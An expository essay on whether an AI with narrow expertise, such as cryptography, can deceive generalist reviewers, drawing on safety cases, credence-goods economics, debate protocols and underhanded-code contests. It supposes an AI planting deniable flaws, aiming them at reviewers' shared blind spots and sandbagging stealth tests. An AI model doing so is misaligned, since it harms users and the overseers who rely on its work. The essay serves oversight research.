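# Narrow expertise and the deception of generalist reviewers

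## What the claim says

Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, ask whether narrow expertise is enough to deceive generalist reviewers. Companies let AI systems write software, run experiments and draft research, and people or other AI systems check the work before it is used. These checks depend on the reviewer being able to tell sound work from unsound, which is least certain when the author knows more than the reviewer.

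Suppose a company asks an AI model to write a module that encrypts its customers' records. The model is about as good as the staff at most things, such as planning projects, writing memos and reading people, but it is excellent at cryptography, and nobody at the company is. It deliberately puts a weakness in the module that lets anyone who knows of it read the records. Four competent programmers review the module and approve it, because the code is tidy, the comments make sense, and records are still intact after being encrypted and decrypted. A cryptographer might have recognised the weakness, but the programmers miss it. Everyday use of the module gives them no reason to look again, because weak encryption runs just as smoothly as strong encryption.

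This hypothetical case is easy for the model because nobody asks it a hard question, hires a cryptographer, or tries to break the module. Much of the disagreement about narrow expertise is about how often real reviewers check so little.

### Terms

The model in the example has local superiority, meaning that it knows more than its reviewers in one field but is not more capable overall. General superiority would mean being more capable than the reviewers across nearly all fields, including reasoning about what people will notice, what they will believe and when they will become suspicious. Both terms are relative to the reviewers, so the same model may have no superiority over a team of good cryptographers.

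The four programmers are generalist reviewers. A generalist reviewer is a competent person or AI system judging work outside its own speciality. The definition requires competence because nobody doubts that an author can fool careless or unqualified readers. A specialist reviewer has training in the field of the work under review. The same person can be either, depending on the work. For example, a cryptographer who reviews a change to the payroll database is acting as a generalist.

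Sabotage is deliberate damage to work that its author presents as sound. A planted flaw is an error that an attacker, or an experimenter testing reviewers, puts into a program or paper on purpose. The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that a reviewer or group of reviewers finds. A planted flaw is deniable if it looks like an honest mistake when found. Entrants to the Underhanded C Contest, a competition in writing innocent-looking malicious programs, tried to make their flaws deniable. Even if a reviewer finds a deniable flaw, the company may repair it and go on trusting whoever wrote it.

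Adding reviewers helps less if they share a blind spot, meaning the same gap in knowledge or attention. Suppose each of the four programmers has a one-in-five chance of finding the weakness. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If all four learned the same things and skipped the same things, so that either all of them find it or none do, the probability stays at 80%, the same as with one reviewer.

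A result check tests what the work does or produces. It can take much less knowledge than reading the work, since someone who can't follow a bridge's drawings can still watch what happens when heavy lorries drive over it. The programmers ran a result check when they confirmed that records came out intact, but this only tested whether the module worked, and the flaw was in how well it kept data secret.

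*Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as behaviour that systematically induces false beliefs in ways that serve outcomes other than truth-telling. By this definition, a system can deceive without consciously intending to, and the term applies to models as well as people.

### Three positions

What might be called the sufficiency view holds that greater expertise in one narrow area is enough by itself to deceive generalist reviewers. A reviewer can object only to what she can see is wrong, and a flaw that takes expert knowledge to recognise looks to her like correct work. The author does not have to be a good liar, because the deception requires only handing in the work and not mentioning the flaw. The work's difficulty does not give the author away either, because honest experts also produce work that their colleagues cannot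 follow, and the colleagues are used to it. This view seems to be more a background worry than a thesis, and no prominent figure defends it in this simple form.

On the conditional view, local superiority is enough to deceive reviewers only if they just read the work, the results do not expose the flaw, and no specialist looks. On this view, the company in the example had a weak review process, and a better one would probably have caught the flaw without anybody becoming smarter than the model. This view also lacks a well-known advocate, although an organisation that pays for an outside security audit is acting on something like it.

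The generality view is that deception needs general superiority. Besides knowing how to weaken the module, the author must predict how the reviewers will behave, including which parts they will read closely and which tests they will think of. It must also keep its account consistent across the code, the documentation and what it has told colleagues, and be able to answer questions without exposing the deception. These tasks require skills other than cryptography, so an author who is brilliant at cryptography but ordinary at everything else will slip up somewhere.

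Google DeepMind made an argument related to the generality view in its 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument in two steps. First, to cause severe harm, a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short on at least one of the two, according to the company's tests. The first step is based on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking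 over their company, so an AI under comparable oversight would have to match those employees.

Matching the best humans at stealth is a lower bar than general superiority. Stealth is also a particular skill, which a system could conceivably have while being mediocre elsewhere. Such a system would be superior to people in two narrow areas, cryptography and managing its reviewers, but not more capable than people overall. Google DeepMind's argument and the generality view share the premise that mastery of the subject matter is not enough by itself to deceive reviewers.

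Barrett and colleagues reply that nobody has established this premise. They found no worked examples or formal threat modelling supporting the analogy with employees, and they offer two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single accepted change passed ordinary controls and caused the damage without any covert skill.

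The counter-examples are weaker than they look. Both were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, which is a single incident costing more than $1 billion. More importantly, the results exposed both errors almost as soon as they were running. The two cases do show that a saboteur who wants only immediate damage, and does not mind being discovered afterwards, may need little stealth. But the saboteur in the encryption case needs the weakness to go unnoticed for months, and the crashed computers and runaway orders don't show how feasible that is.

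Duan and colleagues cite findings that models are more likely to game evaluations, for instance by behaving better when they detect a test, if they are larger, trained to reason at length, or given access to memory. If the capacity to mislead rises with general capability, that favours the generality view. But detecting a test is different from hiding a flaw in a module, and a correlation across models of different sizes does not show that hiding a flaw requires detecting a test.

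The three views differ mainly on what happens when a reviewer asks a question. Suppose one of the four programmers asks why the module does a step in an unfamiliar way. On the sufficiency view, the model gives a technical explanation that the programmer cannot assess, and the matter ends. A defender of the generality view expects a follow-up question, then a comparison with the documentation, then a second programmer who remembers a different explanation. Eventually, a model with average social judgement contradicts itself or picks a lie that sounds odd. On the conditional view, the outcome depends on whom the programmer asks, because going back to the model shows her only how persuasive it is, while consulting a cryptographer may remove the model's advantage.

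### Why the answer matters for AI

If the sufficiency view is right, undetected sabotage becomes possible well before AI surpasses people overall. A model would need to surpass people in one field and have work to do there. Tests of stealth would give little warning, because a model could fail them all and still get a weakened module approved. Barrett and colleagues already judge that Google DeepMind's stealth tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use.

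If the generality view is right, developers have more time and know roughly what to monitor, namely how well a model predicts people and keeps a story consistent. On the conditional view, the danger depends on the reviewers as much as on the model, so an organisation could reduce it now by hiring specialists and testing results. That costs money, and there may not be enough specialists. One of Barrett and colleagues' objections to relying on human oversight is that AI systems may produce more output than people can realistically review. The shortage of reviewers would presumably be worse in cryptography than in programming.

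The stakes are highest inside AI companies. Duan and colleagues note that developers routinely use current systems to design, optimise and evaluate the next ones, so a deception there can distort the developers' understanding over several generations of models. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar route to harm, in which a current model weakens a company's safety infrastructure and a more capable successor exploits the weakness. A model with one narrow strength could contribute greatly to this kind of harm if that strength applied to the right part of the infrastructure.

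### How uneven AI abilities are in late 2026

The concept of local superiority matters because AI systems improve at different rates on different tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the November 2026 results of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In its original results, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in the November update and found some abilities still growing exponentially.

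Models are still weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects the length of task a model can manage to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

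Models' abilities are also uneven within single professions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents working on their own at the company had success rates of 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. A "field" in which a model surpasses its reviewers may therefore be much narrower than "programming" or "biology". Cryptography is a realistic candidate, since Anthropic reported in July 2026 that one of its models had found an attack on the HAWK signature scheme.

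Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the speed-up in AI progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers and developers can therefore train models intensively. So models may be gaining local superiority first in fields where results are relatively easy to check. That is good news if the conditional view is right, though a program can pass every automatic test and still leak secrets. Judgement about people seems to lag, which is good news if the generality view is right.

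Judgement about people may not be a single skill. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, but it suggests that a system can be bad at understanding people and still good at satisfying whoever marks its work. The second ability may be the one that matters for sabotage.

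### Ability and inclination

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to deceive reviewers from its inclination to do so. It lists generating outputs that deceive users and monitors among the capabilities that could undermine oversight, and it defines such capabilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about what the system experiences. Researchers have elicited relatively simple examples of deceptive outputs from recent models in laboratories, but it is disputed whether a model would produce them unprompted, in real work, for aims of its own.

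The question of narrow expertise concerns only ability. This makes it easier to answer and allows the use of evidence about humans, since a specialist who misled his colleagues for money shows what someone can do with expertise, whatever the motive. Google DeepMind chose to argue from inability for a related reason, which is that a developer who can show that a model is unable to do severe harm covertly does not have to prove that its aims are good. Ability is harder to separate from motive when measuring it, because a model inclined to hide its abilities could deliberately do badly on a stealth test. Barrett and colleagues object that the safety case contains no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do this.

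## What theory says about checking someone who knows more

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all studied how a person can rely on someone who knows more than she does. Their answers differ, mostly because they allow the person who knows less different ways of checking. In philosophy, a novice can listen to experts and ask others about them. In economics, a mechanic's customer can see whether the car starts and can refuse to come back. In computer science, the checker can also choose the questions, which helps a great deal.

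### The novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice in his problem has no opinions in the field, or none she trusts enough to use, and no time to become an expert before she must decide. Because she cannot assess the question herself, she has to assess the experts. Goldman was partly answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks the novice can have reasons for her trust, and he lists five possible sources of them.

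A novice can rarely judge experts' arguments on their merits, because much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell whether it is true. But she can watch how they answer each other's objections. If one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

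She can ask whether other experts agree, and here Goldman gives a small piece of mathematics. Apply it to the encryption module, and suppose that reviewer X approves 90% of sound modules and 60% of weak ones. X's approval is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the module is sound, and this ratio measures how strong the evidence is. If reviewer Y is equally reliable and makes up her own mind, the two approvals together have a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In general, Y's approval multiplies the ratio by

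P(Y approves | X approves, module sound) / P(Y approves | X approves, module weak).

If Y is just as likely to go along with X in both cases, whether she follows X always or only 40% of the time, this factor is 1 and her approval adds nothing. This can happen even if the two reviewers never talk to each other, because, as Goldman observes, people in one field often take their opinions from the same third person. A second reviewer's approval also adds nothing when both reviewers share a blind spot and the flaw lies inside it.

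The novice can also consult appraisals by other experts, including degrees and professional qualifications. She can look for interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. She can also look at track records, which he considers possibly the best source. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the prediction was right. A novice who repeatedly sees an expert's predictions come true can conclude that the expert knows something, without learning any astronomy herself.

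Most of this evidence helps the novice find out who knows more. A saboteur with local superiority does know more, so his qualifications and past successes are genuine, and they would reassure the four programmers about the person they should worry about. A track record exposes bad work only if the failures eventually become visible. A weakness in encryption may never become visible, so the saboteur could even build a spotless record on sabotaged work.

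Arguments are more useful, but only if an opposing expert challenges them. An ordinary review has only one expert, so the programmers have no exchange to watch. Evidence about interests should remain the most useful because it bears directly on honesty. A company can find out who pays a human consultant, but finding out what aims training has given an AI model is much harder. Agreement among experts also remains useful if the other experts are independent and have examined the module themselves. In practice, that means hiring specialist reviewers, as the conditional view recommends.

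Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use these criteria well even when they have them. To judge whether a scientific consensus is independent enough to count, for instance, a novice must know how much researchers in that field should rely on one another, which varies even between branches of one discipline. Track records are easier to judge for repairs than for maintenance. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but that doesn't show the old ones needed replacing. Dishonest experts make this harder by trying to confuse the record, as Levy says the organised opponents of climate science have done.

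Levy compares the novice to what philosophers call an epistemic trespasser, an expert who relies on her own judgment to settle questions in someone else's field. The description fits a generalist reviewer well. For example, a good programmer who reads cryptographic code and declares it secure is trespassing, and her competence in her own field may make her more confident than she should be.

The objection is strongest for the cases Levy has in mind, long public disputes with credentials on both sides. He concedes that when a criterion gives an easy answer, people have usually applied it already and settled the dispute. A company reviewing a module has an easier task, since it can pick its own second expert and nobody is running a campaign to discredit her. Levy's account of how people use the criteria is more useful here. He thinks they extend trust from sources they already trust to new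 ones. On that account, a company with one reliable cryptographer can ask her to recommend others, but without one it has no trusted source to start from.

### Services the buyer cannot judge

Economists study a similar problem with credence goods, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973 for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after buying them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define them more exactly as goods and services where the seller knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs. A mechanic, for example, can cheat a customer by doing less than the car needs (undertreatment), doing more than it needs (overtreatment), or billing for work he has not done (overcharging).

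In their model, every customer's car has either a minor or a major problem, and the customer does not know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. Afterwards, the customer sees only whether the car works. He is therefore satisfied in three of the four combinations of problem and treatment, and discovers that something went wrong only if the car had the major problem and got the cheap treatment.

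Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that sellers in this market will be honest, at no extra cost, under three conditions. Customers must be equally likely to have the major problem and must value a repair equally. Once diagnosed, a customer must go through with the treatment. And the market must have either liability, which means a seller cannot supply the cheap treatment to someone who needs the expensive one, or verifiability, which means a seller cannot charge for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one.

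Verifiability works through prices. Suppose a cheap treatment costs the mechanic 2 and an expensive one costs him 6. If he charges 6 and 10, he earns 4 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If he charges 6 and 8, he earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so he gains by undertreating. Customers who know his costs can work this out from the price list and will avoid him, so competition or self-interest pushes sellers towards equal margins. Under liability, the mechanic has to deliver a working car and tends to charge one price, so he gains nothing from unnecessary work.

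The argument from equal margins also assumes that a seller with nothing to gain either way will do the right thing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer state this openly, and they admit that assuming customers know the seller's costs is very strong. Neither assumption fits sabotage. A saboteur wants the damage for its own sake or for some outside reward, so equal margins do not make him indifferent, and his reviewers cannot see what he stands to gain.

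### The experiment with 936 participants

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory on 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four customers traded for 16 rounds. Each customer had an even chance of needing the expensive service, and a service that met his need was worth 10 points to him. The cheap service cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6, as in the example above. Customers saw the prices and could decline to trade, in which case both sides got 1.6 points. The researchers varied whether the rules imposed liability, verifiability, both or neither, and measured efficiency as the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

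| Safeguard | Customers who traded | Undertreatment of those needing the expensive service | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability only | 82% | ruled out | 84% |
| Both | 82% | ruled out | 81% |

The theory predicted full efficiency for each safeguard on its own. Liability came close, but verifiability did no better than having neither safeguard. Under verifiability, sellers posted equal margins in only about 4% of cases. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which reward undertreatment. Sellers who did post equal margins still sold the expensive service to 40% of the customers who needed only the cheap one, although they gained nothing by it. So the assumption that an indifferent expert behaves well also failed in the laboratory, though the number of cases was small.

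Market pressure did not make up for missing liability. When customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, trade without either safeguard rose from 45% to 63%, but efficiency did not rise significantly. Competition among sellers raised trade to 73% but left efficiency at 13%. Customers protected themselves mainly by declining to trade, trading in 32% of rounds after undertreatment compared with 57% after adequate service. This defence depends on customers noticing bad service, and the buyer of a weakened encryption module would not notice it.

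Even with neither safeguard in place, and so no incentive to be honest, 27% of sellers supplied what the customer needed in all 16 rounds. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, discuss a later study that explains the results by such differences in character. Equal margins still produce honest service if some sellers are kind, but not if some are spiteful, meaning that they prefer their customers to be worse off. Liability works with selfish, kind and spiteful sellers. This is the most useful result for the question of narrow expertise because the spiteful seller is the closest thing in this literature to a saboteur.

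Verifiability does not seem to solve the problem among AI systems either. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulates markets in which language models play both the experts and the customers. Under verifiability, the model sellers mostly set prices that rewarded the cheap treatment, and the model customers avoided them. Competition did not appear to discipline the sellers.

### What liability could mean for an AI system

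In the experiment, "liability" meant that the rules made undertreatment impossible. Legal liability allows undertreatment but makes someone pay for it afterwards, and it is less clear what that would achieve with an AI system.

An AI model has no money to lose. If the company that built or deployed it must pay for the damage, the company has a reason to hire specialists and test results. That would help, but the model's own incentives would change only if the developer responded to discovered sabotage by retraining or withdrawing it. Either way, somebody must trace the harm back to the module. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe how hard this already is when the expert is human. A repaired car may run well when its owner collects it and show the old fault weeks later. A long guarantee would cover that fault, but the car may also break down for unrelated reasons while the guarantee lasts.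 Stolen customer records could likewise have leaked in many ways, and a flaw in the module would not prove sabotage if it could pass for an honest mistake.

A closer match to the experiment would be a rule that work must pass a test of what it is supposed to do before it goes into use. The company would have somebody try to break the module before installing it. This result check can block the work and protects against spiteful authors as well as careless ones, but only against flaws that the test can reveal. Liability is easy to enforce in the standard model because everyone can see when a car won't start. Secrecy is more like the goods in another branch of the literature that Dulleck and colleagues mention, such as organic food and dolphin-friendly tuna, where the buyer observes neither what he got nor how much good it did him.

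### How a weak checker can verify a stronger author

In the 1980s computer scientists, among them Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, developed the theory of interactive proofs. An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying, and a verifier with little computing power. In a good procedure, an honest prover with a true claim can nearly always convince the verifier, and no prover, however powerful, has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

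In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. A friend says that one is red and the other green. He holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time, but if they are the same, she can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

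In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. One example is working out who wins some board games under perfect play. So a great advantage in ability does not guarantee that an author can deceive a checker, which makes the sufficiency view false as a general claim.

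It may still be true of code review. The colour-blind man asks questions that his friend cannot prepare for, whereas a reviewer usually reads whatever the author hands her. The colour-blind man is also testing a precise claim. "This module keeps records secret" becomes precise only when somebody specifies what an attacker can see and do, and it may take a cryptographer to do that correctly. A machine-checked proof also needs such a specification.

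Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei tried in 2018 to extend the idea to questions that have no exact mathematical form. They proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a less expert judge and each tries to win. Suppose one debater defends the encryption module and the other objects to a particular function. The defender gives three reasons why the function is safe, and the opponent attacks the weakest. They continue until they are arguing about something small enough for the judge to check, such as whether a number that should never repeat does repeat. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole module, because the opponent has led her to the flaw in the defence.

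In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer. In the mathematical model, a judge with limited time who hears that expert can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof that she can check quickly. If she instead hears two debaters who both play perfectly, she can settle any question in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a far larger class.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, say debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They doubt that this holds when the judge can understand neither the truth nor the lie. Their formal model assumes, without proof, that a judge with no ability in the subject picks between the two debaters at random. A judge who can check the last small step of a debate would do better than that, but in a technical debate that step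 might well be too technical for the judge to check. Their alternative procedure lets the experts change their minds and narrow the disagreement to a single point. In a trial with AI judges, it led to 62.1% correct verdicts, compared with 49.2% for debate.

They also concede that both procedures are vulnerable to fundamentally dishonest models. Debate, however, is meant to handle one dishonest debater, because the opponent wins by exposing the dishonesty. It is vulnerable when both debaters try to keep the flaw hidden, which is easy to imagine if they are copies of the same model. Debate also assumes an opponent about as knowledgeable as the author. If the model that wrote the module is the only system with its command of cryptography, the company has no suitable opponent for it.

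### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

An honest debater can lose to a dishonest one even when they are equally able. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called the reason the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after trials with human debaters. The dishonest debater gives a long argument in which every step looks plausible. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but neither can say which.

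For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain huge number has no factors. Bob knows she is wrong because he has run a quick test that shows a number has factors without finding any of them. The judge does not understand the test and can only check individual divisions. Alice divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these assertions is false, but neither Bob nor Alice can find the factor that would show which one. If Bob challenges a range at random, he will probably choose one of the 999 true assertions and lose. The judge cannot distinguish Alice's argument from a sound one that Bob has failed to fault.

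This is awkward because Alice knows no more than Bob, and does not even know where her own argument fails. An author might therefore successfully defend a bad module without understanding it any better than the opponent does, as long as the defence is long enough and the judge insists on being shown the mistake.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

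In the example, Bob can give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. If we treat the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The judge now has a reason to reject the conclusion, although nobody has found the mistake. Alice would have to show that a particular estimate is too low, and she cannot do this reliably because she does not know which claim is false either. Bob no longer has to solve a harder problem than Alice did, which her trick depended on.

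The guarantee assumes that the judge gets the smallest claims right and that the two debaters have comparable computing power. Its most demanding assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not change the probability of the conclusion much. Alice's argument is far from stable, since raising the probability of each claim from 99.9% to 100% raises that of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. But an honest argument with a thousand indispensable steps is just as unstable, so an honest prover has to find a more stable one, and the theorem does not establish that one always exists. Finding one seems especially hard in security. One bad step can ruin an otherwise excellent encryption scheme, so an honest case that a module is secure may well depend on every step being right.

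### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an evaluator by her partition, which sorts everything she might be shown into groups of things she cannot tell apart. One evaluator is at least as sharp as another if she can tell apart everything the other can. Often neither of two evaluators is sharper overall, because each sees differences that the other misses.

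The programmers in the encryption example can tell whether a module is tidy and whether it runs, but they can't tell strong encryption from weak if both modules are tidy and both run. Since an evaluator's verdict can depend only on what she perceives, they must either approve both or reject both. Trying harder with the same abilities will not change that.

Mahran proves that a system that separates everything its evaluator separates can ignore its extra distinctions and behave exactly like a less capable system. A system that sees less than its evaluator cannot imitate a more capable one, because it must give the same answer to two inputs that the evaluator knows to be different, and a thorough evaluator will notice. Passing a test therefore sets a lower bound on a system's ability to draw distinctions, but no upper bound. An evaluator who treats failures as signs of concealment will flag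 honest systems that see less than she does, while a perfect concealer passes.

Mahran writes mainly about hiding abilities, but the result about verdicts applies equally to flaws. He writes that concealment requires "only local sufficiency wherever the evaluator can look", not superiority everywhere. This is about as close as the theoretical literature comes to stating the sufficiency view.

However, the theorem is weaker than the quotation sounds. It shows that a suitable disguise exists, but the system may not be able to find it. To pass as a particular weaker system, it has to know how that system looks to the evaluator. On the generality view, a narrow expert will lack this knowledge because it is about the evaluator rather than cryptography. But Mahran points out that a failed disguise does not expose the system either, since a system that behaves differently from its target might be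 taken for some other honest system. The evaluator learns something only if she already has an idea of how honest authors behave. A programmer who has never worked with a cryptographer, for example, may not notice that an explanation is odd.

Adding an evaluator helps only if they can distinguish cases that the existing evaluators cannot. A fifth programmer with the same training as the other four would not help the group distinguish anything new, but a cryptographer would, even if she is a worse programmer than any of them. Two reviewers with different gaps in their knowledge can together detect more than either could alone, so a company does not necessarily need one reviewer who knows more than the author in every area.

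Mahran applies the same reasoning to sources of evidence. An author who controls one source can use it to hide only what all the other sources miss, provided that the author cannot interfere with those sources and the evaluator checks the sources against each other. The model's own explanations all come from one source, which it controls. A log it cannot write to is a separate source, and so is a test run by somebody else.

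The theory leaves out memory from one question to the next. It also treats an evaluator as either able or unable to make a distinction, whereas real reviewers often miss flaws they could have seen.

### A model of detection

As an illustration, suppose there is a probability p that a reviewer has the knowledge needed to recognise a particular planted flaw. If she has it, she finds the flaw with probability d, and if she lacks it, she never does. Her chance of finding the flaw is therefore pd.

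Now let k reviewers read the work. If what each of them knows is independent of what the others know, the flaw survives with probability

(1 − pd)^k.

If they all have the same gap, then with probability 1 − p none of them has the knowledge and the flaw is safe. With probability p all of them have it, and the flaw survives only if each one overlooks it. The total is

(1 − p) + p(1 − d)^k.

With p = 0.2, d = 0.6 and k = 3, a generalist reviewer has a one-in-five chance of knowing enough and, if she does, a 60% chance of noticing the flaw. A specialist reviewer has p = 1 and the same d, so she is no more careful than the others. The table gives the probability that the flaw survives.

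| | Three generalists | Three generalists and one specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Independent gaps | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Same gap | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Author aims at a gap they all have (p = 0 for generalists) | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Adding the specialist helps far more than adding another generalist. The flaw has a 40% chance of getting past her alone, and seven generalists with independent gaps would do about as well. If the generalists share a gap, no number of them would match her. The flaw would have a 28% chance of getting past ten reviewers with independent gaps, but an 80% chance of getting past ten with the same gap.

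Repeated sabotage shows the same contrast. Suppose the author plants one flaw in each of five pieces of work. If the reviewers' gaps in knowledge are independent from one review to the next, the chance that all five flaws survive is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. If the reviewers share one lasting gap that covers all five flaws, the chance stays at about 80%. Reviewing more work therefore catches an author who relies on luck, but does little against one who has found something the reviewers never learned.

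The formulas so far apply to a flaw placed at random relative to what the reviewers know. An author who knows the limits of the reviewers' knowledge can choose a flaw beyond them. For the generalists p is then zero, and the flaw survives no matter how many of them read the work or how carefully. Knowing the reviewers therefore helps the author deceive them, as does knowing the field. Suppose the author has only an even chance of placing the flaw in a gap that all the reviewers share, and otherwise does no better than chance. With three reviewers whose gaps are independent, the flaw survives with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.68, or 0.84.

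This only partly supports the generality view. To get past the programmers, the author has to know that none of them is a cryptographer, which he might learn from their job titles or their comments on earlier work. He does not have to predict what they will say at lunch or keep up a false story for months. To lower the specialist's p as well, he would have to know things about cryptography that she does not. If the company does not tell him who will review the module, he cannot rule her out as a reviewer.

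## Programming contests in hidden malice

The numbers in that model are only illustrative. Real examples of code written to get past a reviewer are hard to find because saboteurs rarely publish it. Programming contests provide a partial substitute. Since 2004, some have given prizes for programs that look right but secretly do harm.

### Miscounted votes and lost luggage

Daniel Horn, a student at Stanford University, ran the first such contest, the Obfuscated V Contest, around the 2004 US presidential election. Entrants had to write a program that appeared to count votes correctly but favoured one candidate, either always or only on election day. In *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, Horn (2004) traced the idea to an older contest in unreadable code and to then-current scandals over electronic voting.

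The rules in Horn's *The Obfuscated V contest* (2004) required programs that cheated only on election day to count correctly in a trial run the day before. Judges would then read the entries, pick the program that looked most correct, and run it. If it miscounted, it won; otherwise, they moved on to the next. Entrants earned a bonus if the total number of votes was still correct.

Scott Craver, a computer engineering professor at Binghamton University in New York State, entered Horn's contest and started his own the next year. His Underhanded C Contest ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Craver was partly responsible for the gap, and in *2009 Winners!* (Craver, 2013) he apologised for announcing the 2009 results years late. C is a widely used programming language that gives programmers close control over the computer's memory and does little to prevent mistakes.

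Each year Craver asked entrants to write a program that did an ordinary job and secretly did a malicious one. In 2008, the program blacked out parts of an image, but someone who knew the trick could recover them. In 2009, entrants wrote luggage software for an airline that sent a bag astray if a check-in clerk typed the right comment. The 2013 program measured how closely two users of a social network were connected, and secretly gave its author access to everyone's profile. The main goal, according to the Underhanded C Contest's *About*, was code that "easily passes visual inspection by other programmers".

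### Why short and deniable code scored higher

Craver gave more points to short programs. In the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2005 challenge*, he explains that a huge source file looks less innocent because an author can hide a lot in it. Shostack + Friends' *Weak Crypto Contest* (2007) quotes that year's rules, which warned that a file of more than 200 lines was unlikely to win. The 2008 winner needed only 55 lines, according to the Underhanded C Contest's *2008*. Craver did make exceptions, and the Underhanded C Contest's *2007* describes that year's winner as a big program with an unusually good flaw.

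Readable code scored higher for much the same reason. A reviewer may reject a program simply because she cannot follow it, and clear code removes that excuse. The contest winners hid their flaws in programs that a reviewer could read in full in a few minutes, unlike the dishonest debater in the obfuscated-arguments problem, who needs an argument too long for anyone to check.

Deniability also earned points. Craver told Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, that an entrant's first goal was to hide the bug so well that nobody noticed it, and the second was deniability. The Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* offers more points for a flaw that could pass as a beginner's error. This scoring may help explain why so many entries imitated common mistakes, but the imitation also made them easier to catch, because programmers already have tools for finding such mistakes.

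### Software for nuclear inspectors

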